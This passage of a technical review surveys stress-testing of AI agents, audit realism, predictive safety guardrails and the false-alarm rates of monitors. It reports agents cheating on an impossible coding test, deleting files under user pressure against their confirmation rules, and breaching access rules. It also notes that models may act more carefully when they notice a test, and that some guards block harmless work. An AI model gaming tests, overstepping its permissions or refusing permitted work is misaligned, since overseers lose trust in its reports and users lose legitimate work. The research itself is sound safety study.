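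Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The search then had three steps:

1. Draw many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
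3. Run the agent from there, and start again with new conditions if it succeeds.

This search typically found a fall within 33 attempts and a crash within five, while random testing needed about 110,000 attempts for a fall and 1,000 for a crash. The same network also made importance sampling more efficient. The search drew every starting condition from the ordinary distribution, so it could not cause a failure by inventing an impossible situation. The equivalent for deletions would be to pick the riskiest-looking cases from the servers an agent works on.

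The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. If older agents mostly deleted files still in use, their mistakes may not help find the failures of a newer agent that fails only when it relies on an outdated backup log. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent could still fall. Retesting an agent only on past incidents could similarly give false reassurance.

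### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during the simulation, such as how other pilots or drivers behave. With that much control, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, "failures can almost always be reached". An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. They therefore search for the most likely path to a failure:

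$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

Here $x_t$ is the event chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ is the simulation's state at that step, and $E$ is the set of failures. In practice, the search adds up the events' log probabilities. If the path ends without a failure, the search subtracts a penalty based on how far from failure the path ended.

In the directory example, suppose the penalty is 100 for each surviving copy of the records. A path in which a migration left this directory with the last copy has a probability of 1 in 200 and scores ln(1/200), or about −5.3. A path in which an intruder destroys every other copy on the day of the deletion might have a probability of 1 in 10 million and score about −16.1. The search therefore ranks the migration higher. Any path in which a copy survives scores below −100, however likely it is. If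 the penalty were only 1, a path with a 50% probability and one surviving copy would score about −1.7, higher than both disasters.

This objective ranks failures by likelihood, but it doesn't exclude far-fetched ones. If other copies are known to exist, the intruder may be the most likely disaster left. A user could have the search omit failures below a minimum probability. With a language model, the search should use the probability of the event rather than of the exact words, because an ordinary event described in unusual words would otherwise look improbable.

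A far-fetched result can also mean that the search stopped too early. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by tree search, the method Lee and colleagues used, and found them more efficiently. The original objective does not distinguish minor failures from severe ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a modified score that weighs severity as well as likelihood. A search over deletions would need a similar score, because otherwise it would stop at a minor loss, such as an afternoon of work.

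Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, so these figures are not accident rates.

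Many of the near-collisions were still improbable. In some, a pilot initially did the opposite of what the system advised, and in others a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought these sudden accelerations were even rarer in reality than in their simulator, which left out the earlier traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. As with importance sampling, the results depend on how accurate the simulator's probabilities are.

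A second version of the method ran two systems side by side and searched for events that led to a near-collision with one but not the other. It found 28 paths in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39. The same comparison could remove some false alarms about deletions. A user could search for futures in which deleting the directory causes a disaster but moving it to cheaper storage does not. This would exclude a company-wide bankruptcy that would happen either way, but keep the loss of the last copy, which only the deletion would cause.

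### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can guide a search of this kind or write the scenarios themselves. In *Learning from Risk*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make simulated traffic more dangerous. A generator trained on recorded traffic first produced ordinary scenes. The language model then read a description of each scene, identified a possible conflict and set the weights of the search objective, for example to favour a narrow gap between two cars. The search adjusted the cars' movements to meet that objective.

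| Method | Rare, dangerous scenarios | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic generator alone | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| With random changes | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| With a language model | 22.8% | 52.3% |

Random changes, which need no language model, also produced most of the increase in dangerous scenarios. The language model's advantage was 1.2 percentage points, which would be only one or two scenarios if the figures come from the 120 trials that Wang and colleagues describe. Its clearer benefit was a smaller loss of realism. The test classified scenarios as rare using measures such as the time left before a collision, so it measured how dangerous they were, not how often they happen. In a separate comparison, even the "relatively safe" scenarios ended in a collision 96.2% of the time, which makes it hard to tell how much danger the language model added.

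Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, the best-known early system for testing agents that use software, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). A language model wrote what each tool would return, so the agent could be tested without a real bank account or file system. The standard emulator wrote ordinary responses. An adversarial emulator, which arranged the environment to make a failure more likely, exposed more genuine failures. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen, but the share of real failures it missed is unknown.

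ToolEmu used a fixed set of 144 test cases. Newer systems also generate the cases and put pressure on the agent over several turns. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) began with seven expert-written scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more for each kind, and automatic filters kept 60 of them, for a total of 1,072 scenarios. In each run, one model played a user who pushed the agent towards a mistake, simulated tools responded to the agent's actions, and a judge read the full record. The 12 agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B.

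Two human reviewers checked 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, correct risk labels and suitable tools. In 95.9% of their reviews, the scenario was at least acceptable on all three. The judge's safety verdicts were less certain. On 160 recorded runs, individual human labels matched the judge's 78.1% of the time, about as often as pairs of reviewers agreed with each other (80.0%). These figures don't show how many "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms, because they also count disagreements over runs the judge labeled safe.

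One run closely resembles the directory example. A user whose workspace was almost full asked for a list of old files that could be removed. After Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the candidates, the user told it to remove the largest batch without stopping for "item-by-item confirmation", and it did. The judge called this unsafe because the agent's rules required explicit confirmation of the exact files, though someone could reasonably argue that the user had authorised the deletion. Some of the files might still be needed, but nothing in the scenario indicates that the agent deleted any of those. The run shows that the agent broke its rules under pressure, but not that the deletion would have caused a loss.

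### Realism and false alarms

AI companies use similar methods to audit their models. In 2025, Anthropic released a tool called Petri and used it to test 14 models. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation to investigate, and an auditor model simulates the user and the tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor can normally roll back the conversation and try another approach, which makes the audit a search. Judge models then score the conversations and pass the most worrying ones to people for review.

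An unrealistic audit can raise a false alarm about something that would never happen in use. It can also miss a danger if the model notices that the situation is artificial and acts more carefully. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

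In the main test, the auditor gave a coding agent a bug to fix and a test that no honest solution could pass, then checked whether the agent cheated. The win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This suggests the crude setting was not the only cause of the cheating, although the test covered only one kind of behaviour.

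The same materials did not help in a higher-stakes scenario, where the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly reports that more realistic user messages did not make whole conversations more convincing, apparently because the scenarios were harmful and the exchanges had an unnatural structure.

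A low win rate is weak evidence that a severe scenario is impossible. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real conversations with one another, it rated the harmful ones as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A true account of an agent deleting a company's database and all its backups might also look like a test. Conversely, a simulation could be perfectly convincing and still describe the loss of records that the directory never held.

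*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which searches for accidental harm by agents that operate computers, uses a more direct check. A proposed harm must be possible with the files, applications and permissions in the description, not hypothetical ones. This would exclude a rollout in which the deletion destroys a server that the description doesn't mention. But applied strictly to the old directory, it could also exclude the forgotten migration, which is also unmentioned. For hidden facts, it may be better to accept anything consistent with the description and label it as an assumption to check.

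Starting from a real situation leaves less for the simulator to invent. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them towards a chosen situation. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits built from scratch. The comparison used only ten original sessions, and the auditor had at most three exchanges with the agent, so the result doesn't show that a month-long simulation would stay as convincing.

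Even realistic audits don't measure how often failures happen in use. In Lim and Neo's audits, the targeted behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of cases, depending mainly on the situation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out a behaviour, and calls that choice "largely arbitrary". The 47.1% figure in Jia and colleagues' study has the same limitation.

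### Rare cases and blind spots

The aircraft tests support the objection that adversarial search finds cases too rare to matter, but they also produced a counterexample. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining vertical separation. Lee and colleagues describe this as very rare, yet the teams developing ACAS X and TCAS were both working on a fix.

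A single severe case can justify a fix that has little downside. If a one-minute check for other copies always prevented the 5,000-hour loss, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 300,000. A fix with a larger downside needs a better estimate of how likely the case is. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts, and Lee and colleagues say the designers must weigh those alerts against the probability of each scenario.

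The search can also miss failures that its simulator cannot produce. In the aircraft tests, the sensors had no noise and pilots always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near-collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice. When the search found nothing in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a failure.

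Making scenarios more realistic can also hide failures. Anthropic found that some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after it made Petri's scenarios more realistic, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models never noticed them. A drop in reported failures could therefore mean that the test raises fewer false alarms or that it misses more dangerous behavior.

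A language model can write about almost any event, so its search space is much wider than an aircraft simulator's. But it still has to generate the right mechanism to find a failure. In the PocketOS incident, the cloud provider's system deleted the backups along with the database. A simulator that assumes backups always survive could run thousands of rollouts about intruders and fires without finding that loss. Giving it the provider's deletion rules would probably help more than prompting it to search harder.

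## Tests of consequence prediction as a safeguard for acting agents

Predicting that a deletion will destroy a backup helps only if the prediction stops the deletion. Predictive guardrails are designed to prevent such harm by checking each action before the agent carries it out. Agents with these guardrails often break fewer safety rules, but several tests suggest that good forecasts are not always the reason.

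### How a predictive guardrail works

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Most guardrails judge whether an action looks safe at the moment the agent proposes it. Chen and colleagues give an example of what this misses: an agent changes the system's version of Python to get one project running, and so breaks other software that relied on the old version. SafePred works as follows:

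1. A language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules, including a general rule against drifting from the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting "export_old".
3. A predicting model receives the action, the screen, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps. It forecasts the immediate result (400 gigabytes of free space) and the longer-term effect (records that nobody can recover).
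4. The same model lists the rules that these results would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the model explains the danger, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The guardrail makes one forecast per action. It doesn't simulate later events step by step, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. So it will usually not mention a loss that would appear in only a few forecasts out of a hundred, unless a rule points to that loss. A rule such as "never delete data without confirming that another copy exists" would protect the old directory better than the forecast would.

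With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a test that uses desktop software. On WASP, a test of attacks hidden in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both tests.

The WASP attacks cause immediate harm, so they reveal little about delayed consequences. OS-Harm includes some tasks with delayed risks, such as storing passwords unencrypted. The agent complied on 93.2% of those tasks without a guardrail and on 100% with SafePred. These percentages imply 44 tasks, so the improvement came from three of them.

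A general instruction to be safe, without any forecasting, also reached 100% on these tasks, but the agent then completed only one of them (2.3%). SafePred clearly completed more. Chen and colleagues report a completion rate of 35%, though their figures for the other tasks imply about 25%, close to the 23% without any guardrail.

They also had several guardrails label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. A model that judged the steps without forecasting was right 89.4% of the time and flagged only 2.5% of the safe steps. Forecasting made little difference here, as one would expect when the dangers are immediate. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% per step would lead to at least one false alarm in 60% of harmless 20-step tasks.

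### Training a guard to forecast

SafePred mostly relies on general-purpose models. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a guard model, VANGUARD, to predict where an agent's run is heading. Language models wrote simulated runs, including the tools' responses. The researchers cut each run at key decisions, and GPT-5.5 labelled the part before the cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarised what came after it. This produced 75,180 examples.

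VANGUARD learned two tasks: to write a summary of the likely future, and to judge safety from the run so far together with that summary. Each predicted summary $S$ earned the reward

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S,s)+\lambda u,$$

where $s$ is the summary of what came next, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how well the two agree, and $u$ is the average score of the safety judgments that used $S$. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a forecast earned as much for leading to the right verdict as for being accurate. But language models wrote the futures it was compared with. If backups always survive in those simulated runs, VANGUARD has no reason to predict that one will be lost.

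Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.1% of cases with VANGUARD, 23.0% on average with six other defences and 39.7% with no guard. Only one benchmark measured the guard's effect on ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 68.0% of them both with VANGUARD and without a guard.

The best evidence that forecasting helped is that the guard performed worse without it. When Xiong and colleagues trained a version without the forecasting task, the success rate of attacks on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 14.9%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 68.0% to 52.6%. A guard that had only become stricter or more lenient would have improved on one of these measures. Keeping the training but leaving out the written forecast also hurt both results, though less. That comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not try replacing the forecast with unrelated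 text of the same length.

With $\lambda$ raised to 0.75, attacks succeeded only 3.4% of the time, but the agent completed just 46.4% of its ordinary tasks. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this version blocks harmless work, yet anyone who looked only at the attack results would choose it.

VANGUARD also needed access to most of a run. With only the first quarter available, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on the same three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% without a guard. Most of the protection came from evidence that appeared later, which may be too late to prevent a deletion.

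### Advice compared with enforcement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: no forecasts, advisory forecasts that the agent could request and ignore, and enforced forecasts, where a guard modelled on SafePred blocked actions it rated too risky. In the main test, the same model was the agent and made the forecasts.

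The table below covers four models in two environments. HarnessAudit gives agents digital office work, limits the tools and data they may use, and scores safety and completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench gives them simulated household chores, and its figures are the percentage of chores completed with every safety check confirmed. Each cell lists the results without forecasts, with advisory forecasts and with enforced forecasts, in that order.

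| Acting model | Office work: safety | Office work: completion | Chores done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

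Enforcement made all four models 3 to 10 points safer at office work, though three of them completed less of it. In the household environment, enforcement helped only Gemini. Advice had no consistent effect in either environment.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a forecast in the household test, yet its score fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when forecasts were available. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so a five-point difference between household results may be noise. Only Gemini's gain and GLM's loss stand out by that standard.

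All four models made limited use of the forecasts. They requested one in 25% to 47% of the office runs and at most 16% of the household runs. In the office runs, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the forecasts, but the rate at which unsafe actions became safe was 0% to 20%.

Enforcing forecasts used 6.3 times as many tokens per office task as working without them, and 3.2 times as many per chore. The overall pattern was the same when a different model made the forecasts. With Qwen acting and either Gemini or DeepSeek predicting, enforced forecasts improved safety at office work and slightly reduced completion, while advice reduced safety.

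Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately. Seven models read recorded runs up to a certain point and predicted whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the first step, but accuracy hardly changed because most steps are harmless.

The "first step" here is the action the agent has just proposed, so the models did best when they had to look ahead least. But the test was harder than forecasting the effects of one action, because the models also had to guess what the agent would do next. Deleting a last copy loses it whatever the agent does afterwards, so the drop in recall may overstate how hard that loss is to forecast. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, was an exception to the drop, with fairly steady recall when asked about later steps directly.

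### When safety improves without foresight

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. In the most extreme version, they reversed every risk judgment, so the guard blocked actions the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated dangerous. Qwen's safety score on office work rose from 85.1 with the real forecasts to 90.1, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

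The reversed guard scored well on safety without any useful foresight. It blocked the actions that looked safe, and because most actions are harmless, the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. A higher safety score therefore shows that a guard restrained the agent, but blocking actions at random could have the same effect. To show foresight, a guard has to block a larger share of the dangerous actions than of the harmless ones.

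The real guard partly passes that test. It raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2 points, which would be hard to achieve by blocking at random.

When the researchers replaced the explanation of the danger with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score was 88.6, again higher than with the real forecast. The guard was still using the original risk judgments to decide what to block, so this score doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. Completion fell to 71.9 without the real explanations, which seem to have helped the agent find a safe way to finish the job.

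Another version of the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and observed the result instead of forecasting it. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion, so its own forecasts had been limiting its performance. Qwen and GLM were no safer than with forecasts.

Individual runs show how a correct warning can fail. In one chore, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the guard allowed it although nothing had become safer. In other runs, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. One filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded a breach of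 its access rules.

### Wrong forecasts and unused ones

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong forecast that closely resembles the directory example. A script clears a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The model predicts a harmless clean-up on the assumption that the setting exists, as it normally does on the service where such scripts run. On the agent's machine the setting is empty, and the command deletes system programs instead.

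Imgrund and colleagues tested two models that simulate a computer terminal, using 700 short scripts written to be hard to predict. The better model correctly predicted the exit code, which reports whether a program succeeded, for 97% of the scripts that finished normally. Its accuracy fell to 49% for scripts that ran out of time or memory and 31% for those that ended in an error, though only 13 scripts were in this last group. The researchers conclude that both models tend to predict success. When a script checked for a network connection that the machine didn't have, both models predicted a working connection, and one cited a "typical" setup as the reason.

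Results on scripts this difficult don't establish the error rate in ordinary work. Exit codes are also a lenient test of whether an agent can foresee harm, because a command that deletes the wrong files usually finishes without an error.

A single check can be wrong, so running more of them might help. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a purchase can't be undone. Before buying, the agent simulated the checkout and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping, until it reached a limit on the number of checks.

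| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |

All seven agents in the study benefited from some checking, but only some kept improving beyond the first few checks. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations where the simulation is less accurate. Mistaken rejections could also contribute, since each one steers the agent away from a correct product. The differences of two or three points for GPT-5 may be due to chance. Wrong purchases are a common failure, so the test provides little evidence about how extra checks would affect rare ones.

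Agents given a perfect simulator may not use it, or may do worse with it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out moves in an exact copy of their environment, such as a puzzle game or a robot task, before making them for real. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of these tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Success rates fell for six of the nine models, and requiring models to simulate first made the results even worse.

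Agents failed more often when they simulated more, although hard tasks may cause both. Qian and colleagues observed that agents often simulated to confirm a plan they had already chosen, then repeated the simulation without making progress. They recommend simulating and comparing several alternatives, such as deleting the directory and moving it to cheaper storage.

### How many alarms are false

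Other monitors read the record of an agent's run and raise an alarm if the run looks unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 such alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were about safe runs. Precision would be much lower where unsafe runs are rarer than in these tests.

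Any increase in the monitor's threshold would have discarded true alarms along with false ones. When Yan and colleagues ranked the alarms by the monitor's own risk score, the two kinds were mixed throughout the list.

A threshold sets how readily a guard warns, while discrimination is how well its scores separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, one can calculate discrimination from the recall $R$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

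$$d'=z(R)-z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Moving the threshold changes $R$ and $F$ together but leaves $d'$ the same. A guard whose output is random has a $d'$ of zero.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides suitable figures, though they cover content moderation rather than agents' actions and come mostly from small, older models. Every model decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful. The last column is calculated from Hu's error rates.

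| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 27% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81% | 10% | 2.2 |

Llama flags almost everything and OLMo flags very little, but the guards differ in more than their thresholds. Gemma catches as much as Llama with a third of the false alarms, and GPT-5.4 mini catches far more than OLMo at the same false-alarm rate. Changing the thresholds could not close these gaps.

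Good discrimination on a balanced test can still be too weak when dangers are rare. If GPT-5.4 mini's threshold were strict enough to flag only 0.1% of harmless texts, its recall would fall to about 18%, assuming the bell curves remain accurate that far out.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed 13 models 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 ordinary ones, and asked for a warning whenever danger was developing. Much of the difference between models seems to come from their thresholds for giving a warning. Models that gave more correct and well-timed warnings also raised more false alarms (correlation 0.64). The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but many of their extra warnings came before any danger was visible.

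How well Claude Opus 4.7 told dangerous videos from ordinary ones also depended on the setting. In scenes of daily life, its first warning was well timed in 56.2% of the accident videos, and it raised a false alarm in 22.7% of the ordinary ones. In driving videos, these figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. *PaSBench-Video* suggests that dangers at home look unusual, such as open flames, while ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash. Old directories are more like traffic, because one that holds an archive can look the same as one that holds junk until someone opens them.

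### What false alarms cost the reviewer

Most obviously, false alarms take up time, since someone has to investigate each one before dismissing it. They can also reduce trust. Yan and colleagues cite research by Chancey and colleagues (2017) as evidence that repeated false warnings make people trust a system less and respond to it less often. *PaSBench-Video* makes the same point using work on weather warnings and alarms from hospital medical devices. Neither study measured this effect on people who review agents' actions.

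A gain in recall can be cancelled out if false alarms make the reviewer trust the guard less. In an invented example, a guard catches 80% of dangerous deletions and the reviewer takes 90% of the real warnings seriously, so together they stop 72% of the dangerous deletions. Lowering the guard's threshold raises its recall to 95%, but because of the extra false alarms, the reviewer now takes only 70% of the real warnings seriously, and the share stopped falls to about 67%. Tests should therefore measure a guard's recall together with how the reviewer responds to its warnings.

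Sorting the alarms can save reviewers time. Hu found that sending the least confident decisions to a person reduced the error rate among the rest for every model, though by varying amounts. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to put the alarms most likely to be false first, so that reviewers could clear them quickly. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, the model found a third more false alarms than the best existing method of its type. But 5% of 510 alarms is about 25, so the improvement is only a few cases. Its ranking of the whole list scored 0.64, where a perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.
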